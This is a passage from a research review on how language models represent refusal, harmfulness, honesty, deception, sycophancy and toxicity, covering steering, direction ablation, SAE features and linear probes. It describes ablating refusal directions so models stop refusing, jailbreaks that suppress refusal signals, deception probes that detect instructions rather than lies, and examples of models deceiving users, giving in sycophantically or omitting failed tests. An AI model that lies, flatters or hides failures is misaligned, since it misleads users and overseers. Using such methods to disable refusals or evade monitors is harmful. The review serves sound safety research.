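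*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example of different internal changes producing the same behavior. A probe direction and an SAE feature's direction both turned wrong answers into refusals, with indistinguishable effects on behavior. But the probe direction moved activations towards those of refusals, while the SAE feature's direction produced a different pattern, dominated by words that open a sentence.

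### What ablation leaves behind

Ablation separates the kinds of refusal more clearly than steering does. When Joad and colleagues ablated a single direction derived from safety prompts, Gemma refused almost none of the requests in the safety categories. It still refused 34 to 45% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous, humanizing or beyond its abilities. The researchers report a range of roughly 30 to 50% across the three models, but the rate for incomplete requests was only 11% in Llama and 15% in Qwen. They chose the test prompts based on Gemma's refusals, so Llama and Qwen may not have refused all of them before ablation.

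One direction therefore doesn't control every kind of refusal. But some of the remaining refusals may not be refusals in the usual sense. A text-only model can't transcribe a recording, regardless of the state of its refusal mechanism. Asking for missing information is also different from declining to help. Three of the researchers labeled responses to check their automatic classifier, and they disagreed with each other on about 11% of the responses, including some that asked for clarification or gave partial help.

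Ablating any one of the 11 directions in Gemma stopped at most 14% of refusals across all kinds. Ablating the direction for incomplete requests stopped none, not even refusals of incomplete requests, yet adding that direction made the model refuse nearly everything. A direction can evidently cause refusals when added without being what makes the model refuse ordinary prompts.

Joad and colleagues also ablated directions built from a mixture of all 11 kinds. In their main comparison, this stopped 70 to 87% of refusals, which they interpret as evidence of a shared core. These figures match the best of several recipes in the appendix, and the figure for Qwen matches a recipe that used prompts from a single dataset. Averaged over random draws of prompts, the mixed directions stopped between 27% and 79% of refusals, depending on the model and the recipe. There seems to be a shared component, but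 its apparent size depends heavily on the choice of prompts.

SAE features show a similar pattern. For each kind of refusal, the researchers listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, most strongly associated with refused harmful prompts rather than answered harmless ones. About 880 features were on all 11 lists. The others were more specialized, and some were linked to legal disclaimers or to short replies like "I don't understand". Steering with only the top ten features for each kind again raised both refusal and over-refusal.

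The core probably has fewer than 880 features. An SAE uses few features at a time, so a list of 1,000 may include many that barely distinguish the two sets of prompts. The shared harmless prompts would also make the lists more alike. The features that appear in every list don't have a clear common meaning either. An automated labeling method described one as a request for harmful public messages when the researchers used all their data, but as a request for an unsupported format when they used only prompts beyond the model's abilities.

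### Recognizing harm and refusing

A model can recognize a request as harmful and still comply, or refuse one it represents as harmless. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used such cases to separate the recognition of harm from refusal. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn.

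Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to other harmful requests than to harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model refused, so the same accepted requests were closer to the harmless requests that the model answered. The difference between the two groups' mean activations gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between these directions was only about 0.1.

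This cosine is weak evidence by itself because the two directions differ in both concept and token position. If the model used different coordinates at the two positions, the cosine would be low even for a single concept. Steering a harmless request along either direction also makes the model refuse, so refusal rates can't distinguish them.

Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the question to whether a request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The table shows the typical result.

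| Request | Answer without steering | Steering | Answer after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | No | Add refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Add refusal direction | No |

The last row is the most informative. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it to a harmful request should have made "Certainly" more likely, but the model switched to "No". Only the harmfulness direction changes the answer as a judgment of harm should. What the refusal direction represents is less certain. It may promote "No" and other negative openings rather than a decision to decline, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as a shallow refusal signal.

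Further evidence comes from fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests, which changes their refusals but leaves the harmfulness signal largely the same. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) also suppress the refusal signal much more than the harmfulness signal. Later work builds on this distinction. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that ties the two directions together, and *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports that in some languages harm remains detectable in the activations of models that fail to refuse.

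Joad and colleagues' data raise a problem for part of this account. In Gemma, they compared harmless prompts labeled as refused with harmless prompts labeled as answered, using a token just before the response. The usual direction compares refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, and its cosine with the new direction was only about 0.10. The two should be much more alike if activations near the end of the prompt mainly reflected refusal, as Zhao and colleagues found in Llama and Qwen models. The direction separating refused from accepted harmful prompts also had a cosine of only 0.28 with the direction separating refused from answered harmless prompts.

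The two studies used different models and may have labeled refusals differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But the difference between them suggests that refusing a harmful request and wrongly refusing a harmless one may involve different directions, at least in Gemma. It also means the standard "refusal direction" may largely be a harmfulness direction in some models.

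The recognition of harm may be less unified than refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that different kinds of harm don't converge on one direction, though their directions share a structured space.

### A dominant direction with secondary ones

If refusal is fairly uniform but its triggers are varied, the triggers must be combined somewhere. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied how this happens by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks and comparing its activations before and after. At each layer, they fitted the linear map that best predicts the new activation from the old one:

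x_after ≈ Wx_before + b

If training had no effect, W would be the identity matrix I and b would be zero. They therefore broke W − I into perpendicular components, ranked by how much of the change each accounts for.

With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, one component explained nearly all the change in the first ten layers. The number of components needed rose in the middle of the network and peaked around layer 20. In later layers, the largest component predicted refusal about as well as a trained probe. Removing it at layer 25 eliminated the fine-tuned model's ability to refuse.

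The smaller components responded to features of the prompt other than harm. One at layer 14 responded to words like "imagine" and "hypothetical", and worked against the dominant component in later layers. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks, and slightly strengthened the dominant component. When a third was removed, the model stopped refusing one style of jailbreak but still refused the others. So a secondary direction can control one kind of refusal, even though the dominant direction controls every kind.

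Refusal may resemble a composite, such as socioeconomic status, more than a reflective construct. A harmful topic and a role-playing frame could both contribute to one refusal signal without having a common cause. Unlike socioeconomic status, however, this signal would be a real quantity inside the model that later layers respond to. The output could then be unidimensional even though its triggers vary along several dimensions. Those triggers wouldn't need to correlate with each other, which would explain why different kinds of refusal have different directions.

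Some of Pan and colleagues' results do not fit this account. Suppressing most of the secondary components reduced refusals, but it moved activations along the dominant component away from the values typical of harmless prompts. If the secondary components worked only through the dominant one, suppressing them should have moved activations towards those values. Pan and colleagues also describe the trained probe as an aggregate of many safety directions, but its cosine with each component was near zero. An equal combination of ten perpendicular components would have a cosine of 0.32 with each, so the probe must combine far more than ten or rely on something else.

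The method also captures only what fine-tuning changed, so it would miss any recognition of harm that the model already had. The secondary components respond to jailbreak styles, as expected given that the training data consisted largely of jailbreaks.

### A general factor or separate constructs

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) give the best recent defense of the single-direction account in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They define a behavior's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress it, with little or no improvement from adding more. They extracted one, two, three and five directions by three methods in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and counted only coherent responses as successes. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough in both models. Several distinct directions worked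 about equally well, as expected if there is a single readout.

For refusal in general, even five directions weren't enough. Wang and colleagues mainly tested this by instructing the model to refuse every request, including harmless ones, and following that instruction may involve quite different processes from ordinary refusal. They also built these directions from refusing and compliant responses, whereas the safety directions came from prompts alone. The result shows that the single-direction account has limits, but not that ordinary refusals of harmless requests need more than five dimensions.

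Whether there is "one component" therefore depends on both the meaning of the phrase and the concept.

| Meaning | Refusing harmful requests | All kinds of refusal | Harmfulness and refusal together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Yes, in later layers | Not tested directly | No |
| Agreement | Mostly | No | No |
| Control | Yes | By adding, but only partly by ablating | No |
| No remainder | No | No | No |

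A bifactor model is a reasonable description of refusal, with a general factor for whether the language model declines and specific factors for its reasons. Steering along different directions has similar effects on whether it declines but different effects on the reasons it gives. However, nobody has fitted a bifactor model to these activations, and the shared harmless prompts exaggerate the general factor in the cosines and probably in the SAE features too.

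Harmfulness doesn't belong in that factor model as another specific factor, because it is a property of the request, while refusal is something the language model does. A language model can refuse a harmless request or comply with a harmful one. Recognizing harm normally leads to refusal, but in Cronbach and Meehl's terms this is a law connecting two constructs, which is no reason to merge them.

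The single-direction account remains a good approximation for controlling refusals of harmful requests. In psychometric terms, these refusals are close to essentially unidimensional. Wollschläger and colleagues found independent directions, which shows that minor dimensions exist, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a developer gains little from steering with them. The approximation is much worse for other kinds of refusal. A refusal score also can't replace a measure of harm, because it can be low for a request that the model's activations represent as dangerous.

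## Honesty, deception and sycophancy

A reader can usually tell from the text alone whether a model has refused, but not whether it has been honest, because honesty depends on how the text compares with what the model represents as true, which the reader can't see. Researchers therefore rely on labelled datasets to define honesty, and the labels often correlate with other properties too.

### What an honesty probe could be detecting

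The table separates four properties that are easy to confuse, using the example of a model that represents Canberra as the capital of Australia. "Intent" is a loose term when applied to a language model, and researchers usually infer it from a goal or instruction in the prompt.

| Case | Statement is true | Model represents it as true | Model asserts it | Intent to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
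| The model answers "Canberra" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A less well-informed model answers "Sydney" | no | yes | yes | no |
| The model answers "Sydney" to deceive the user | no | no | yes | yes |
| The model writes "Sydney" as a line for a character in a story | no | no | no | no |
| The model lists the tests its code passed and omits the ones it failed | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A direction built from two sets of examples can reflect every property on which the sets differ. True and false statements about well-known facts differ both in whether they are true and in whether the model represents them as true, so a direction built from them can't distinguish these two properties. Researchers also usually supply the statements, in which case the model isn't lying.

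Other datasets vary the instructions. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained one probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, as Zou and colleagues had done, and another on role-playing scenarios. A probe can do well on the instruction pairs by detecting the instruction rather than the lie.

This seems to have happened in a study of Google's Gemma 3 models, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), which reports an AUROC of at least 0.998 on data without changes of style. But according to a summary with the same title (Papernotes, 2026), 29 to 41% of the "deceptive" cases in the main dataset may not be real deception, because models sometimes answered correctly even when told to lie. If 29% of the deceptive cases contain no lie, a probe that detects only lies would do no better than chance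 on those, and its AUROC couldn't exceed about 0.86. The probes must therefore be detecting something present whether or not the model lies, probably the instruction to lie.

*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) describes a similar problem with classifiers based on Zou and colleagues' method. Later work found that these classifiers mostly separated factual recall from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

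A single label can also cover several kinds of deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) has separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation by AI agents that use tools. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, and a combined detector for all three had 0.943. Most of the positive cases were falsification, though, so the combined figure is weak evidence of how well the detector finds concealment or equivocation.

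### From one truth direction to two

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. They located the direction with mass-mean probing, which is based on the difference in means.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a model might learn such a direction. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, a model can better predict what comes next by tracking which kind of text it is processing. The paper's one-layer toy model first memorized individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false. This mechanism could explain why a model represents the reliability of a text, but not why it would represent its own honesty.

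Early truth probes could fail on negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions:

x ≈ μ + τ(t_G + p·t_P)

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A difference in means from affirmative statements gives t_G + t_P. Among negated statements, true and false ones differ along t_G − t_P, so the gap in their scores is proportional to

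(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the two vectors are equally long, the probe can't distinguish true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, it labels the true ones false and the false ones true. If the vectors are at right angles, however, t_G separates true from false for both affirmative and negated statements. A detector based on this two-dimensional subspace classified simple statements with 94% accuracy and more complex lies with 95%, according to the summary of *Truth is Universal*.

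### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test of whether truth directions generalize. They argue that a model contains truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work across all domains to ones that work in only one. Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

They built datasets for five kinds of truth:

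- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (whether an action is wrong)

They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice science questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a short biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. A case was deceptive if the model switched to the user's answer, and honest if the user favoured the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both kinds of case, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

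For "expectation-inverted" lying, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers count true statements as lies.

Logistic regression probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two lying datasets. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

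The failure on expectation-inverted lying isn't clearly a failure to detect lies. A probe would score near 0 on this dataset if it tracked only the truth of the statement, and near 1 if it tracked compliance with the user's expectation, so a score of 0.55 fits neither explanation. Many people would also say that an actor hasn't lied if he accidentally says something true while playing a liar. Researchers who define lying as misleading someone could reasonably leave this dataset out.

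Sycophantic lying is a more serious problem for a general honesty probe, though the model may sometimes have sincerely changed its mind, as a person might when a Stanford physics professor disagrees. The model switched answers in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it was confident. To reduce the number of sincere switches, Ying and colleagues kept only cases where the model's original answer had a probability above 0.5, or only those where it was correct, and both filters gave similar results. Some of the remaining switches may still be sincere, and a truth probe should not flag those.

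The datasets also differ in format. The researchers supplied the true and false statements, whereas the model generated its own multiple-choice answers under pressure from a user. Some of the failure to transfer may reflect the format rather than the concept, as with the function vectors that changed between open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Ordinary cosine similarity gave a poor account of which probes transferred. Many pairs of probes had cosines near zero, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. Ying and colleagues instead used

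cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / [√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B)]

Here w_A is the probe being transferred, w_B is a probe trained on the target domain, and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. The Mahalanobis cosine gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 1 along one coordinate and 0.1 along another, and the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, but their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.83 because they differ only in the second coordinate, where the activations vary little.

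The difference matters in real models because the activations in this study effectively varied along fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions. Across pairs of datasets, Mahalanobis cosine similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

Ying and colleagues leave open the theoretical reason for this close fit, but much of it follows from the definition of Mahalanobis cosine similarity. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the similarity is the correlation between the scores. Because w_B separates the classes almost perfectly in its own domain, a probe that agrees with w_B there will also nearly agree with the correct labels, and AUROC measures how well a probe's scores separate those labels.

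The measure explains transfer but can't predict it for a new kind of deception, because calculating it requires a probe already trained on that kind. It does bring the geometry closer to psychometrics, because researchers could calculate it for every pair of probes with one shared Σ and get the correlation matrix that a factor analysis needs.

### Failed transfer and successful pooling

Honesty may still have a general direction despite the AUROC of 0.55, but the success of the pooled probe does not show that honesty is one thing.

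Suppose every kind of dishonesty lowers a general coordinate by 2 standard deviations. Falsehoods also lower a second coordinate by 10, and insincere praise lowers a third by 10. If the coordinates vary independently, the best probe for falsehoods gives the second coordinate five times as much weight as the general one, because the second separates the training data more easily. The probe's AUROC on insincere praise is then only 0.61, although the general coordinate alone would get 0.92 on both falsehoods and insincere praise.

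Pooling can also succeed without a shared construct, as it did in the two-number model. If ten kinds of dishonesty had nothing in common and each lowered a different coordinate by 10 standard deviations, a probe that summed the ten coordinates would still have an AUROC of 0.99 on every kind, even though its direction would be a composite of ten unrelated ones.

The pooled probe's success is therefore useful for monitoring, but it isn't evidence of a common cause. The same caveat applies to *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which found support for a universal boundary between true and false. According to Ying and colleagues, its probes lost about 25% accuracy on new data when trained on a single dataset, but generalized robustly when trained on more than 40.

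### Erasing truth one direction at a time

Ying and colleagues looked for general and specific directions more directly by erasing information from the activations. Their "Stratified INLP" is based on iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction. It has four steps:

1. Train a probe on all domains together and save its direction.
2. Remove that direction from every activation, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until there are five general directions at right angles to each other.
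3. Repeat the process on smaller groups of related domains, to remove what only those domains share.
4. Train and remove four more directions within each domain separately.

The first general direction had an accuracy of 0.85 to 1.00 in every domain. Most of the directions from the last step worked well in their own domain but performed close to chance elsewhere. The paper is inconsistent about how many directions the researchers removed before the last step (14 or 22), so the boundary between "shared" and "specific" is somewhat arbitrary.

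A single component can also produce several perpendicular "truth directions". A probe's weights usually point in a different direction from the difference in means, so removing the weights leaves part of that difference for the next probe to find. Directions that work in only one domain may instead reflect quirks of that dataset, such as how an AI model worded the false statements.

Another method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), avoids the counting problem by removing all linear information about a label at once while changing the activations as little as possible. For a true/false label, it computes

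x′ = x − Δμ · wᵀ(x − x̄) / (wᵀΔμ), where w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

One way to erase truth from a model's activations is to measure it with a probe w and subtract the measured amount along Δμ, the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. The two means are then equal, so no linear probe can tell true statements from false ones better than guessing.

Ying and colleagues erased one truth type at a time and retrained the probes. Erasure guarantees chance performance on the erased type. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data, which erasure does not guarantee, but some no longer transferred to certain domains they had handled well before. When the researchers fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results, it gave the most weight to subspaces shared by three to six domains. This is the study's best evidence against both a single truth direction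 and a separate direction for every domain.

### Steering with general and specific directions

To test whether these directions affect what the model does, Ying and colleagues steered the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(incorrect answer)

Domain-specific directions raised the log ratio of the correct answer's probability to the incorrect answer's by an average of 0.05, so the ratio itself rose by about 5%. The general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07, because it made both answers more likely but raised the incorrect answer's probability by a larger factor. The domain-specific directions that were effective mainly made the incorrect answer less likely.

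They conclude that general directions may be suitable for monitoring but not for steering. But the effects are small, and the test favoured the specific directions, many of which came from datasets of facts. The direction specific to sycophancy did even worse than the general one. The result may mean only that factual directions work better on factual questions, and it doesn't show which directions would make a model less deceptive.

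The poor steering could also come from how they found the directions. INLP collects directions from probes, and Sadeghi and Becker found that the best truthfulness probes steer much less effectively than differences in means. Glover, in *Caught and Corrected*, used a difference in means between honest and deceptive answers from three Gemma 3 models and Llama-3.3-70B. Adding this direction raised the rate of honest responses under pressure from at most 7% to between 77 and 99%, even when the prompt ordered the model to keep lying. A direction for deception can evidently steer a model well, at least in the scenarios Glover tested.

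### Sycophantic lying before and after post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which only predicts text, into a chat model that follows instructions. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes transfer better to sycophantic lying in base models than in chat models. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and 0.74 and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The probes' directions were also more similar in the base models.

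They suggest that this separation may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the evidence is a correlation between two effects of the same training. Post-training could make models more sycophantic for other reasons, such as rewarding answers that users like, and change the geometry as a side effect. In two Qwen models, the separation appeared only when the researchers regularized the probes more strongly, so its size depends partly on the method. The truth probes were also fairly weak on sycophantic lying in the base models, so post-training can't be the whole reason the probes fail.

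### A line, a subspace or a cone

Kumar tested whether deception probes in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters detect a single direction, a subspace with several dimensions, a cone, or the model's uncertainty about the next token.

Uncertainty is the easiest explanation to rule out, because its correlation with the probe scores never exceeded 0.454 and removing its influence lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

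Kumar also rejects a single direction, because one dimension gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. According to Papernotes, the dimensions were principal components, and five of them brought every model above 0.90. Principal components are ranked by how much the data vary along them, not by how well they separate lies from honest answers. The logistic regression probe that scored at least 0.998 is itself a single direction. The result therefore shows only that deception isn't the largest source of variation.

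A permutation test found no significant linear subspace within any domain, although five or more principal components together recovered the signal. Kumar takes this to mean that deception is spread over many weak features. But a single direction with little variance could produce the same pattern, because it would overlap slightly with many components. The study's abstract gives no conclusion about the cone.

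The probes' failure to transfer between datasets is better evidence against a single direction. They failed even when Kumar allowed for the possibility that different layers work best for different kinds of deception. But the probes may have missed a direction that exists, as in the example with a weak general coordinate.

Tests of writing style suggest that a probe trained on one style can miss a signal in the model's activations that generalizes across styles. For the largest model, such a probe had an average AUROC of 0.485 when the style changed to, for example, pirate talk or Shakespearean English. After training on four of the eight styles, the probe scored 0.983 on the four it hadn't seen.

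The evidence for cones is more direct for simple facts. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) adapted the method Wollschläger and colleagues used for refusal. They asked models whether statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals were accurate, and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. They then trained directions so that adding one would change the answer from "No" to "Yes" for false statements, and ablating it would change the answer from "Yes" to "No" for true statements, without affecting unrelated tasks.

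In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, directions sampled from a five-dimensional cone changed 97 to 100% of answers. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate fell from 100% with one dimension to 27% with five. Yu and colleagues say that adding dimensions generally improves control, but a single direction already changed at least 98.6% of answers in all five models. Their results show that other directions can also change answers, but they don't show that the model needs those directions.

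These directions may promote the answer "Yes" rather than represent truth. The correct answer was "Yes" for every true statement and "No" for every false one, so a direction that only promotes "Yes" would pass both tests. Asking whether each statement is false would distinguish these possibilities. Zhao and colleagues similarly changed the question to separate harmfulness from refusal.

### Agreement, praise and opinions

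Sycophancy includes agreeing with false claims, flattering the user and adopting the user's opinions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) compares sycophantic agreement (agreeing with a false claim), genuine agreement (agreeing with a true one) and exaggerated praise. Its main experiments use only questions that the model answered correctly without pressure, so that ignorance wouldn't be mistaken for sycophancy.

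Praise was clearly different from both kinds of agreement. In Qwen3-30B, the praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards praise changed the rate of praise by an average of 39 percentage points across layers, compared with 8 points for whichever kind of agreement changed more. The researchers added the praise to the responses and had no benchmark of natural flattery, so the result needs checking on real conversations. Still, it supports treating flattery and agreement as separate constructs.

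The case for separating sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement is less clear. Their directions had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 by layer 25. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents two distinct behaviors, but one coordinate for agreement and another for truth would produce the same pattern. If the agreement coordinate is 1 when the model agrees and −1 when it disagrees, and the truth coordinate is 1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, then sycophantic agreement is (1, −1) and genuine agreement is (1, 1). When all four combinations are equally common, comparing each kind of agreement with the other three combinations gives two directions with a cosine of 0. In early layers, before the model has computed whether the claim is true, only the agreement coordinate is active, so the cosine is 1.

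The main steering experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because, without steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Steering it towards agreement in general could therefore raise only sycophantic agreement, and steering it away could lower only genuine agreement. A test on harder questions left more room for both to change, since the model initially agreed with misinformation in about half of its outputs. In that test, steering towards sycophantic agreement affected its target 4.5 times as much as the other behaviors, and the ratio for the genuine agreement direction was 2.9. Generic agreement therefore doesn't fully explain these results, but sycophantic agreement could still be a combination of agreement and falsehood rather than a third component.

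*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared cases where a model gives in to the user on facts with cases where it gives in on opinions. In each conversation, the model corrected a false claim or took a neutral position on an opinion, and the user then pushed back. The researchers compared replies in which the model gave in with replies in which it held firm.

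| Measure | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of factual probe on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| AUROC of factual probe on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| AUROC of opinion probe on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| AUROC of opinion probe on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| AUROC of combined probe (facts, opinions) | 0.98, 0.95 | 0.92, 0.92 |
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

The two kinds of sycophancy look like nearly one construct in Gemma but two in Llama. The combined probe works well in both models, so a pooled probe's success doesn't establish that there is a single construct. Steering showed the same difference between the models. In Gemma, each vector changed both kinds of sycophancy about equally well, while in Llama, each vector worked much better on its own kind.

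In Llama, using separate vectors for facts and opinions lowered the minimum sycophancy rate from 11% to 9% for facts and from 14% to 7% for opinions. Two adjustable strengths give a researcher more settings to try than one, so some improvement was likely in any case. Baez and colleagues also note that factual steering was weak in Llama, possibly because the direction picked up irrelevant features of the dataset. The size of the difference between the models is therefore uncertain.

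### A circuit shared with lying

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that sycophancy and lying use the same circuit. In twelve models from five developers, Pandey ranked attention heads by how differently they responded when the user stated a wrong answer versus a right one, and separately by how differently they responded to true and false statements. Of the top heads, 40 to 87% were on both lists. Overlap with the heads for instructed lying was lower in most of the models tested, at 25 to 74%.

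Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads appear to help the model use its knowledge to disagree with the user, rather than to store that knowledge. This suggests that the model often agrees with the user even when it has detected the user's error.

Pandey uses "lying" for the difference between true and false statements, and the "sycophancy" direction is the difference between wrong and right claims by the user. Both involve recognizing a falsehood, which a model must do to lie knowingly but also to correct someone. Pandey's result therefore doesn't show that sycophancy and lying are the same act.

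Two concepts can share attention heads but have different directions, because one head can write in many directions. The directions for sycophancy and factual falsehood had cosines of 0.44 to 0.73 in the six models tested. Agreement with opinions used some of the same heads, but its direction was nearly orthogonal to the one for factual correctness, with an absolute cosine below 0.14.

This only appears to contradict the high similarity between factual and opinion sycophancy in Gemma 3, because the studies compare different things under the same names.

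| Study | Positive cases | Negative cases | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Agrees with a false claim | All other responses | Agreement and truth |
| Baez and colleagues, facts | Gives in on a false claim | Holds firm | Agreement |
| Baez and colleagues, opinions | Endorses an opinion | Stays neutral | Agreement |
| Pandey, facts | User states a wrong answer | User states a right answer | Truth |
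| Pandey, opinions | Agrees with a contested claim | Disagrees | Agreement |
| Ying and colleagues | Adopts an answer it had not chosen | Repeats its original answer | Match with earlier belief |

If a model had just one coordinate for agreement and one for truth, Baez and colleagues would find that facts and opinions share a direction, and Pandey would find that they are orthogonal. The results for Gemma fit this account, but the Llama result from Baez and colleagues doesn't, unless flaws in the dataset caused it.

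Pandey also reports that probes trained on the sycophancy prompts detect false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth. Ying and colleagues found almost no transfer in chat models. Pandey attributes the discrepancy to Ying and colleagues' use of full probes, which can learn features specific to one task, whereas a difference in means keeps only what the tasks share. But Pandey's appendix describes the probes that transferred better as logistic regression on the full residual stream, which is also what Ying and colleagues used.

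The timing of the measurements may be a better explanation. Pandey reads activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answers, and includes cases where it then disagrees. Ying and colleagues read them during the answer, after the model has given in. The model may represent the user's claim as false while reading it, but no longer represent its own answer as false while writing it. Applying both probes at both positions in the same conversations would be a simple test of this, but nobody seems to have done it.

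Training a model to be less sycophantic doesn't seem to remove the error signal. Sycophancy fell from 39% in Llama-3.1-70B to 3.5% in Llama-3.3-70B, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Pandey also trained two smaller models to disagree with users who were wrong. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in one and from 52% to 28% in the other, while the AUROC of a probe transferred from sycophancy to false statements changed by less than 0.03.

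## Toxicity

People can judge toxicity from the text alone, unlike honesty. Researchers therefore have hundreds of thousands of human judgements of toxicity, and can check whether these judgements vary along a single dimension before looking for toxicity in a model's activations.

### Whether toxicity is one thing to people

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) uses a common definition of a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Many kinds of comment can do this, so datasets often have separate labels for insults, threats, obscenity and identity attacks (hateful comments about, for example, someone's race or religion).

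*Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (2022) lists how often these labels overlap in 7,459 toxic comments. The counts imply the following correlations.

| | Obscene | Insult | Identity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.74 | | |
| Identity attack | 0.32 | 0.47 | |
| Threat | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Threats look like a separate trait mostly because they are rare. Only 28 comments contained one, and 25 of those were also insults. A rare label can't correlate strongly with a common one. Tetrachoric correlations, which correct for this by treating each label as a cutoff on a normally distributed scale, are about 0.5 between threats and each of the other labels. The same problem affects a well-known set of about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. *Hate, Obscenity, and Insults* (2021) reports that the set has 15,294 toxic comments and 478 threats, so the correlation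 between the two labels couldn't exceed 0.17 even if every threat were toxic.

The correlations also depend on how many harmless comments the dataset includes. Adding 92,541 comments with none of these labels to the 7,459 toxic ones would raise the correlation between insults and identity attacks from 0.47 to 0.66. Toxicity therefore looks more like a single dimension when most of the comments in a dataset are harmless.

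People also disagree about which comments are toxic. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Rob (2017) discusses a dataset of more than 100,000 comments, each rated by ten people, and considers its alpha of 0.45 good for such a task. If a tenth of the ratings were "toxic", this alpha would mean that when one rater calls a comment toxic, a second agrees only about half the time. Some of this disagreement is systematic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that tuning a classifier to individual users improved its accuracy by 86% on average. The Wikipedia labels don't show these differences because, as TensorFlow explains, they record only whether a majority of annotators chose each label.

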